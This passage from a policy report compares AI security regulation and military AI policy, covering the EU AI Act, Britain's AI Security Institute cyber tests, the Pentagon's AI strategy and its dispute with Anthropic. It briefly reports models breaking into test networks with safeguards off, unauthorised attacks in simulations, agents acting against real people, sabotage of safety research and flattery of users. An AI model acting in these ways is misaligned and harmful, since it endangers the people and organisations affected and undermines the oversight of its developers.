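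| Instrument | Binding law with fines, plus a voluntary code | Voluntary agreements and government research |
| What others learn | Enforcement decisions; companies' reports on their models go to the AI Office | Many test results, and free software for testing models |

### Sorting AI by its use

The AI Act's rules mostly depend on what people use AI for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly because of the score. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or helping to keep a power grid safe, if the developer first manages the risks, allows for human oversight and protects the system against attack. Developers of chatbots and image generators mainly have to disclose that the chatbot or image is artificial, and developers of spam filters have no special duties.

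Most of these rules were due to apply by August 2026. In July, days before the deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months. According to its preamble, the burden on companies was heavier than expected because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not in place on time. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission was still publishing draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk when the amendments came out. The transparency duties went ahead on time, according to another law firm, Cobalt.

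| Duty | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as the one on social scoring | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency about chatbots and generated content | In force since 2 August 2026; generators already on sale had until 2 December to start marking their output |
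| Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, policing and power supply | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The delay matters for security because the high-risk rules require protection against outside attackers. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company could launch a poorly protected system in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

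### General-purpose models and the computing threshold

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because they have too many possible uses to be graded by use. All developers of these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also write technical documentation. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause harm across the EU.

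The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text would take 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above it.

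A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computation would imply, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable. A developer can count operations before training starts, whereas the American hacking tests require a model to test. But the amount of computation is a crude guide to danger, especially as developers learn to get more out of each operation.

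The developer of a model in the systemic-risk category must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act therefore covers AI security in two of its three meanings, protecting people from AI and protecting AI from thieves.

### What the code of practice adds

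These brief duties leave unclear what counts as an adequate evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, is meant to clarify this. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories set out in writing beforehand how much risk they would accept. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report explaining why the model stays within that level.

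The code has companies state which attackers they intend to stop from stealing their models' weights. They must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, but have some room to judge which other attackers to expect. This is a more modest aim than stopping a determined foreign government, which Gekker and colleagues thought would take at least five years. If someone steals the weights, the company should send a first report within five days.

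The code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The European Union says in the July amendments that such codes have "limited legal effect" and that signing one doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

The AI Office can draw on the Commission's enforcement powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. For applications that a company builds on its own model, the July amendments also let officials enter business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties. Officials must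 publish their enforcement decisions, which companies can challenge at the EU's Court of Justice.

A developer that has completed the required paperwork can put a model on sale in the EU without waiting for anyone's approval, much as in the United States. Unlike their US counterparts, European officials can act after the release, but this power is much less useful for open-weight models because nobody can recall them.

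### The exclusion for defence and national security

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers a private company that builds a targeting system for an army as well as the army itself. Including these systems would have been hard because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The July amendments changed other parts of Article 2 but not this exclusion.

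The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a developer sells one system to both an army and a fire service, the civilian product has to comply with the Act, although the army's own use stays exempt. A military system comes under the Act if someone later uses it for a civilian purpose, even temporarily. Ordinary policing also falls under the Act, so the same face-recognition software could be exempt when an intelligence agency uses it against foreign spies and high-risk when detectives use it to find a burglar.

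### Can civil rules reach the armed forces anyway?

Armies buy a lot of civilian technology, so civilian rules may affect them even where the law excludes military use. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls the boundary "porous" and describes three ways civil rules can affect defence. They can change which products are on the market. Judges can interpret them in ways that limit what defence bodies may do. They can also make it costlier or riskier to develop military AI, for example by requiring a public register of models that spies could study. PrimerAI, which sponsored the report, sells AI to defence customers and has an obvious interest in light regulation.

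Suppose a French company trains a language model above the computing threshold and sells it to banks and to the French army, which uses it to sort intelligence reports and look for weaknesses in enemy networks.

The army's use is exempt, but the model is also sold to civilians, so the company has to reduce the risk that customers will use it for cyberattacks. If it trains the model to refuse requests for working attack code, the army's cyber specialists get the same refusals as civilian customers. This is Cheverton's first route, and the effect is real. The company can avoid it by making a version without the refusals and selling that only to the armed forces. This should be fairly cheap, because retraining a finished model costs much less than building one. It would be a bigger problem if the company responded to the Act by training a less capable model, since the army can't buy a capability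 that nobody has developed.

The second route applies if the border police borrow the military version during an emergency. That version would then no longer serve only military purposes, and a court might have to decide what legal obligations the company had. European judges have read national security exclusions narrowly before. In 2020, in a case the campaign group Privacy International brought against the British government, the Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law applied when the government made telecoms companies hand data to its intelligence agencies.

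The third route is cost, since the price the army pays covers a share of the company's testing bill. But the army also benefits, because the Act requires the company to guard the weights, and a foreign spy who stole them could study the army's own tool for flaws. Cheverton accepts that civil rules can help, and advises defence ministries to align their technical standards with civilian ones and to borrow civilian safety tools.

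So the argument holds for models that both soldiers and civilians use, though the effect can be good or bad for defence. It is much weaker for a missile guidance system that no civilian would buy. As of December 2026, it also depends mostly on the rules for general-purpose models, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would no longer deal with freedom of speech or with deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. It also said the institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute's list of publications shows a good deal of continuity, although the announcement sounded like a change of direction.

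AISI was already testing models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons in May 2024, nine months before its name changed. Much of what it has done since would count as safety work by most definitions. It has studied whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they flatter their users, and by February 2026 its Alignment Project was funding 60 research projects on making AI systems do what people intend. It also ran a pilot study on AI and productivity at work. The clearest loss is work on bias, which matters a great deal to anyone a recruitment system wrongly rejects. European law will cover that harm from December 2027.

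A model that deceives its own developer therefore falls within the British institute's field but would fall outside the American memorandum's definition of AI security.

### Testing by agreement

AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers voluntarily give it access to unreleased models. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on this basis for years, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and added a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. In 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release that year.

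In mid-2026 AISI also tested open-weight models, which need no such agreement, and found that two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap is shrinking, since it was six to ten months through most of 2025, but it is still longer than Mahmood's estimate of three months for capabilities in general.

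### The Zero Energy test

The institute's best-known tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model can attempt an attack from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI was cautious about interpreting the result because the network was weakly defended and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

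The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with stronger controls. The designers had left a way in for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

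Twelve successes in twelve attempts is an impressive result from a small sample. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The conditions also favoured the attacker, because OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

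The test does show what the model can do if its safeguards fail or someone removes them, which defenders need to know. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the models carried out original security research, which the testers hadn't seen before. This is relevant to OpenAI's own rules, which rate a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had been unable to rule out that rating for Astra, and the institute's test gave it outside evidence on the question.

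The result went first to people who run computer systems. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published with it, argues that such models change how every organisation should calculate risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the practical advice as exposing less to the internet and installing security patches within hours. No British official had to decide whether GPT-6.2 Astra could stay on sale, and no law would have let the institute decide that.

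### Which complaint is more serious?

Critics of the EU complain that its law slows down AI that Europe needs for its own security. The July amendments lend this some support, because legislators conceded that the burden had grown too heavy. But the heaviest duties have yet to begin, so they can have caused companies little more than preparation and uncertainty so far. Large developers' own safety frameworks already had them doing much of what the Act requires for general-purpose models. The Act's preamble also excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure, which keeps many of them out of the high-risk category. Critics would have much better evidence if they could show that a hospital or power company got a defensive tool late because of the Act than they have in general complaints about red tape. Their complaint may well become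 stronger after December 2027.

Critics object that Britain's testing depends on companies' goodwill. Zero Energy illustrates this, because only OpenAI could supply its models with the safeguards switched off. If it had refused, the institute could have tested only the public version and might have concluded that the model was far less dangerous. Companies that cooperate also tend to be the ones that take testing seriously, so a careless developer could be the hardest to examine. By 1 December the institute had not run other laboratories' models on Zero Energy, though it expected to test some.

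The institute's publications give little sign that dependence has also made it reluctant to embarrass its partners. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and it has published a method for getting past the best-defended models' safeguards. It also disclosed a failure of its own, in which agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people and organisations. Outsiders can't know what it has chosen not to publish, but an institute intent on pleasing companies would probably have withheld some of this.

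For the most capable models, the British weakness looks more serious at present. A company could end the British arrangement with an email, whereas in the EU it would risk a fine and the loss of a very large market. But the AI Office has been able to fine these developers for only four months, and it needs people who can run tests as demanding as Zero Energy. In the July amendments, legislators urged the Commission to give the office enough permanent expert staff, which suggests they were not sure it had them.

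Neither approach offers much control over open-weight models. If these models continue to trail the best closed models by four to seven months, then by the summer of 2027 anyone will be able to download one that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. European officials could order the developer to withdraw it and British officials could publish a test of it, but by then defenders would be protected mainly by the patches they had already installed.

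## Military AI policies compared

The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, so a French general has to look elsewhere for rules on using AI. Readers can compare such rules across countries by asking what each government wants military AI for, what role a person must play when AI helps to use force, who approves new systems, and how much of this is public.

*AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares six military powers. The UN's disarmament research institute commissioned it from student fellows at the University of Pennsylvania, who conclude that fear of falling behind has become the main reason for putting AI into armed forces, even in Britain and France. They want governments to bar AI from key decisions about nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. They also want a person to sign off before an autonomous system kills anyone.

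The table combines their findings with American, Chinese and Indian official positions.

| Country | Aim | Human role | Who approves | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Dominance" through fast adoption | Human judgement over force; human control of nuclear decisions | The Pentagon, after testing; a board can waive internal rules | The strategy, but not its classified annex; a lot about nuclear command |
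| China | Better surveillance and command; drone swarms | Human control of "relevant" weapons and nuclear decisions | Top military leadership for nuclear use; otherwise unclear | Diplomatic papers and white papers, with few operational details |
| France | Superiority without dependence on others | Compliance with the laws of war | A defence AI agency oversees projects; a procurement agency buys | A 2019 report, budgets and contracts |
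| Russia | Faster drone and artillery strikes | Commanders lead, at least in practice | Unclear | Mostly outsiders' analysis |
| United Kingdom | New capabilities and "human–machine teams" | Human decision-makers keep a role | The strategy leaves this vague | A 2022 strategy and a parliamentary inquiry |
| India | Deterring China and Pakistan | Human judgement and oversight | A council under the prime minister for nuclear use; otherwise unclear | UN papers and a survey of military uses that omits nuclear ones |

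The study is preliminary by its own description and relies heavily on news articles and think tanks. It cites no official Russian documents, so it compares what Russian soldiers do with what a British ministry has promised. Some of its claims about the United States and China are also wrong when checked against official statements.

### The American acceleration strategy

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from Pete Hegseth. The memorandum orders the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and starts seven pace-setting projects. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a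 target and striking it. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons in hours instead of years. Another project gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models. Each project had six months to produce a first demonstration.

Under Hegseth's memorandum, the newest models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must make this a primary criterion when choosing a supplier. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements that don't come from a statute, and the memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

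The memorandum argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Accepting imperfect alignment to move faster is reasonable for software that summarises supply reports, since someone can correct a bad summary, but it is much riskier for software that helps choose targets. The memorandum requires speed in both cases and doesn't mention what a person must do before the military uses force.

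An older Pentagon directive does cover this for autonomous weapons. But the directive is departmental policy, not a statute, so in principle the board might be able to waive parts of it. Congress has set some limits that the board can't remove. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's guide for the Pentagon's programme managers, notes that the 2026 defence authorisation act imposes binding requirements alongside Hegseth's deadlines. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an analysis from the National Defense University, both armed services committees' versions of the act called for AI governance frameworks and teams to assess models.

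Grantland and colleagues exaggerate the change when they contrast this strategy with a Biden administration that put "regulation over integration". In December 2024, Biden's Pentagon announced its own programme to speed up the adoption of generative AI, covering 15 uses that included command and control. Trump's Pentagon is moving faster and tolerates far less internal checking, but it is heading in roughly the same direction.

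### France and Russia

France also worries about being too slow, but it puts more weight on having its own suppliers. According to Grantland and colleagues, a 2019 official report warned that the armed forces would lose their operational advantage without AI. In 2024 the government created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, to coordinate the work, and it plans to spend €2 billion on defence AI by 2030. The agency oversees an agreement with the French company Mistral to use its models, first for tasks such as maritime surveillance and later for intelligence and cyber operations. AMIAD is also buying its own supercomputer and putting AI into jamming equipment.

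The French government has more influence over a domestic supplier than a foreign one if they disagree about a model, and no foreign government can order Mistral to cut France off. But using a French supplier doesn't determine what soldiers may do with the software. The study notes that France promises to comply with humanitarian law, and warns of errors and over-reliance on AI where standards for testing, auditing and oversight are unclear.

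Russia's policy has come largely out of the war in Ukraine. Its forces have favoured small programs for particular battlefield tasks over one network that links every unit. A program called Glaz works out the coordinates of what a reconnaissance drone's video shows. Groza calculates the range and how to aim the guns, and ZOV Maps shows commanders where their own units are. In 2025 Russia began collecting video, flight data and strike results on a large scale to improve its tactics. Russian officials have admitted that Russia is one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in using drones for command and control. Sanctions also make advanced chips harder to get.

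None of these three programs has to choose a target or fire a weapon. A Russian officer can still give every order, but much less time passes between seeing a vehicle and shelling it. A rule that only required a human decision would therefore do little to restrict these programs. The study also reports that drones are linked to 70 to 80 per cent of casualties in the war, though this figure doesn't measure how many of those drones use AI.

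Britain and India fall somewhere between these cases. Britain is testing pilotless aircraft to fly alongside crewed ones, but the study finds that much of Britain's strategy describes intentions and leaves responsibilities unclear. India has more than 100 military AI projects and reportedly used AI in its 2025 crisis with Pakistan to combine sensor data and rank threats. A senior Indian officer has said that commanders remain responsible for lethal decisions.

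### Human control and human judgement

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares the two main phrases governments use when they promise to keep people in charge of weapons. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China and several other countries prefer "human control".

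In 2023, advisers urged the US State Department to resist the word "control" because it implies that someone directly supervises a weapon until impact. Many existing weapons would not meet that standard, since precision-guided missiles often steer themselves after launch. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the directive, gives a similar reason for leaving out the popular phrase "human in the loop".

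A commander who wants to destroy enemy radars could fire a guided missile at one she has picked out. Or she could send a drone to search a valley for two hours and attack any radar it recognises. The drone might or might not have a radio link to an operator.

| Weapon | Human judgement | Control: someone can always stop it | Control: someone supervises it until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile that nobody can recall | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
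| Searching drone, with an operator watching every attack | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Searching drone with no radio link | Allowed if the commander has good reason to trust it there | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If a policy requires human "judgement", the important decision can come before launch, when the commander considers what else is in the valley and how well the drone distinguishes a radar from a phone mast. A policy that requires "control" means a person must be able to intervene after launch. Read strictly, that requirement would also forbid ordinary missiles, which no major military power intends to give up, so governments that use the word "control" have to interpret it loosely or apply it only to some weapons.

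China's policy leaves open which autonomous weapons it would restrict. In a 2021 position paper at the UN, it said that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control and that countries should try to ensure people can suspend them at any time. It has not specified which systems are relevant. In UN talks in 2024, it proposed a legal ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and measures to reduce the risks of "acceptable" ones. The effect of such a ban would depend on how many weapons counted as unacceptable. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control says that people must bear ultimate responsibility, and its English version introduces the term "human primacy".

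Chinese military engineers are training AI to coordinate swarms of drones and "robot wolves" (ground robots), according to Grantland and colleagues. The state-owned arms maker Norinco has shown an autonomous combat vehicle that uses a DeepSeek model. These projects don't necessarily conflict with China's diplomatic position, because an officer who can halt a whole swarm might count as controlling it. A Brookings Institution report cited in the study found no way to judge with high confidence how mature such weapons are.

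Like the United States, India uses the word "judgement". It told the UN talks in May 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential, but it defines fully autonomous weapons narrowly. A weapon qualifies only if people are out of the loop for all three steps of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A drone might therefore find and select its own targets without counting as fully autonomous, as long as a person gave the final order to attack. India also wants any agreement to exclude uncrewed vehicles, as well as weapons already in use that a person operates or supervises.

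So diplomats from all three countries could sign a statement about keeping humans responsible for the use of force, and their armed forces could still buy different weapons. A more useful agreement would specify which decisions a person must make, when they must make them, and what power they must have to stop an attack.

### The nuclear statement

Nuclear weapons are the area of military AI policy where the United States and China have come closest to agreeing on specifics. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Grantland and colleagues describe this as an agreement to prohibit "AI control of autonomous weapons", but the official American summary that Saalman quotes covers only nuclear decisions and places no restrictions on either country's drones.

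The joint statement leaves a large gap even for nuclear weapons, because AI could influence the decision without making it. If an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered retaliation, a human would still have made the decision. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. That matters because both countries want AI to help with the steps that inform the decision. Saalman reports that China has built AI into radars and early-warning platforms. The head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, testified in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions.

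Weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads pose another difficulty. American policy requires human control when a bomber has a nuclear mission but only human judgement when it has a conventional one, and an opponent watching the bomber take off may not know which rule applies.

The statement may be losing importance. China's 2025 white paper returned to the general phrase about "relevant" weapons, and the Trump administration published no new nuclear posture review that year. These choices don't amount to renouncing the statement, but neither government has made it more precise.

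### Who signs declarations

Broader declarations have been less successful. The REAIM summits bring governments together to discuss responsible military use of AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit signed its "Pathways to Action" document, according to a Reuters report that Grantland and colleagues cite. The United States and China did not sign.

By Saalman's count, 58 countries had endorsed the 2023 summit's declaration and 63 the 2024 one. Part of the fall to 35 may be due to timing, because that figure dates from the summit itself and countries can add their names later. But the loss of American support is a real change, since the United States had promoted both earlier declarations.

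According to the study, China declined to sign in 2026 because the United States refused. This seems unlikely, because China had also declined in 2023 and 2024, when the United States was in favour. The 2024 declaration stressed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a principle China agreed to with Biden two months after the summit, so China probably objected to the forum or to other parts of the text. Counting signatures would make China look opposed to a rule it had publicly accepted.

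### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers, as well as governments, try to limit military AI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic tried to do so. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and permitted offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

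In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on killing without human supervision and one on surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

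The Pentagon held that no company should have a veto over lawful military operations, because officials answer to an elected president and the law, while Anthropic's managers don't answer to voters or commanders. Emil Michael, an under secretary, also warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier who can attach conditions to a critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage.

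On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. When Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, then designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

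Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August the district court in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation.

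The evidence for deliberate sabotage is weak. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it is undisputed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has deployed it. A more serious worry is that a model might refuse a request at a bad moment. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. But the Pentagon tests each model before approving it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The risk of refusals is a good reason to test every supplier's models, but a much weaker reason to single out Anthropic.

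On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warned that companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

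The scope of a demand for "all lawful uses" depends on the law and on the Pentagon's own policy. That policy requires appropriate human judgement but does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's contract was stricter than the government's rules. Someone who compared only official strategies would miss both this limit and its removal. Whatever the courts decide about Anthropic, Hegseth's January memorandum gave officials until early July to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

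## Countries that depend on foreign AI

The Pentagon can write its terms into a contract with an American AI company and retaliate if the company refuses them. Most governments lack this leverage. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, so a ministry in Tokyo or Nairobi that wants to use one has to trust a supplier that answers to a foreign government. Analysts often call the larger of these dependent countries "middle powers".

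### What can go wrong

The supplier's government can cut off access to a model, as a US order temporarily did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. The harm depends on where the model runs. A cutoff stops a model hosted in the supplier's data centre, but an open-weight model on a hospital's own computers keeps running. The hospital might never get the next version, though. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, the economist Alicia García Herrero notes that Chinese laboratories earn little from weights that anyone can use. She thinks they may lack the money to keep competing.

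A foreign government can also spy through its country's AI suppliers. Suppose Tavia's finance ministry asks a chatbot in a foreign data centre to check its secret plan for a devaluation. The question alone would reveal the plan to a spy. Running an open-weight model in Tavia prevents that leak, but the ministry still has to worry about what the model learned in training. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) found that many officials at a UN summit in Geneva were wary of Chinese models with undisclosed training data and answers that favour Beijing's views. An agency that used one to study semiconductor policy, for instance, might get a slanted account of Taiwan's chip industry.

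The third danger is that countries may be forced to choose between the superpowers. Each superpower warns other countries against depending on its rival, and either could require them to give up the rival's help in order to receive its own.

### The options and their costs

Governments have four main ways to respond, and many combine them.

| Option | What a country gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
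| Align with one superpower | The best terms that superpower offers | Little protection if its policy changes |
| Hedge between the two | A second supplier if one withdraws | Duplicate systems, and pressure from both sides |
| Pool resources with similar countries | Bargaining power and shared alternatives | Very large sums and slow negotiations |
| Build a limited capacity at home | Control over sensitive uses, and the skill to check foreign models | Weaker models, usually on foreign chips |

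Chatham House calls alignment "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able" to provide access. It advises governments that take the bet to get written terms, including guarantees of access and the conditions under which either side may suspend the deal. This is sensible, but even with a written guarantee, a Tavian court could not order Washington to grant an export licence it had refused.

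A country can build domestic AI capacity without creating a rival to OpenAI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses "sovereign AI" for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. A modest version would be having enough computers and skilled people to safely run an open-weight model built elsewhere. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A country that lost access to American models could therefore use an open one to find security flaws in its own software, though it would probably be relying on a Chinese model.

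### Pax Silica

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025, when the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed a declaration. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) gives its aim as a "secure, prosperous, and innovation-driven" silicon supply chain. The State Department's plans also cover critical minerals, energy, manufacturing, AI infrastructure and logistics, according to Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). This breadth caused some confusion in India, which signed later. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Indian media presented Pax Silica as a semiconductor group, while the State Department had always said it was more about AI. Others called it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

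Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The declaration isn't legally binding.

The benefits are mostly better access to American technology, investment and supply chains, along with some money. In July the State Department invited bids for three grants of between $1 million and $50 million to build a system that checks where chips and minerals come from and speeds trusted shipments through customs. The system will start with Panama's ports and may later cover other partners.

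"Security" in Pax Silica mainly means that members can still get what they need to build and run AI if a rival, especially China, tries to withhold it. This differs from the three usual meanings of AI security. A country with a secure supply of chips could still use them to run a model that helps criminals.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is a more formal body. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, among them Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories two weeks later, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania. Xinhua's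 *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

According to the ministry's summary, WAICO is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary sets no standard for a safe model and doesn't mention a duty to test models or warn other members about dangerous ones. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI among WAICO's objectives. Veronika Blablová, one of the CEIAS contributors, argues that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of giving AI capabilities to states that lack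 them.

The benefits members will receive are still vague. China has promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system, but Blablová notes that little is known about WAICO's funding or how it will work. She thinks WAICO mostly puts a single label on what China was already doing with individual countries. Qi and Yin (2026) report in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that the training offer is 5,000 places for developing countries over five years. Even if every place went to WAICO members, each country would get fewer than 30 a year on average.

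Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 worries instead that training, standards and contacts between officials will make Chinese ideas about state control of information seem normal, and that members will promote those ideas in more influential bodies. This could happen even if WAICO itself achieves very little.

### Kazakhstan signs twice

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls Kazakhstan a rare example of a country that has tried to bridge the gap between the two blocs.

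Kazakhstan has good reasons to want ties with both Pax Silica and WAICO. It hopes to get technology partnerships and manufacturing jobs from Pax Silica, and a say in AI standards from WAICO. It has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and this year its government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley". Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion across its economy in 2025. A country of 21 million people would not want to lose either source of investment.

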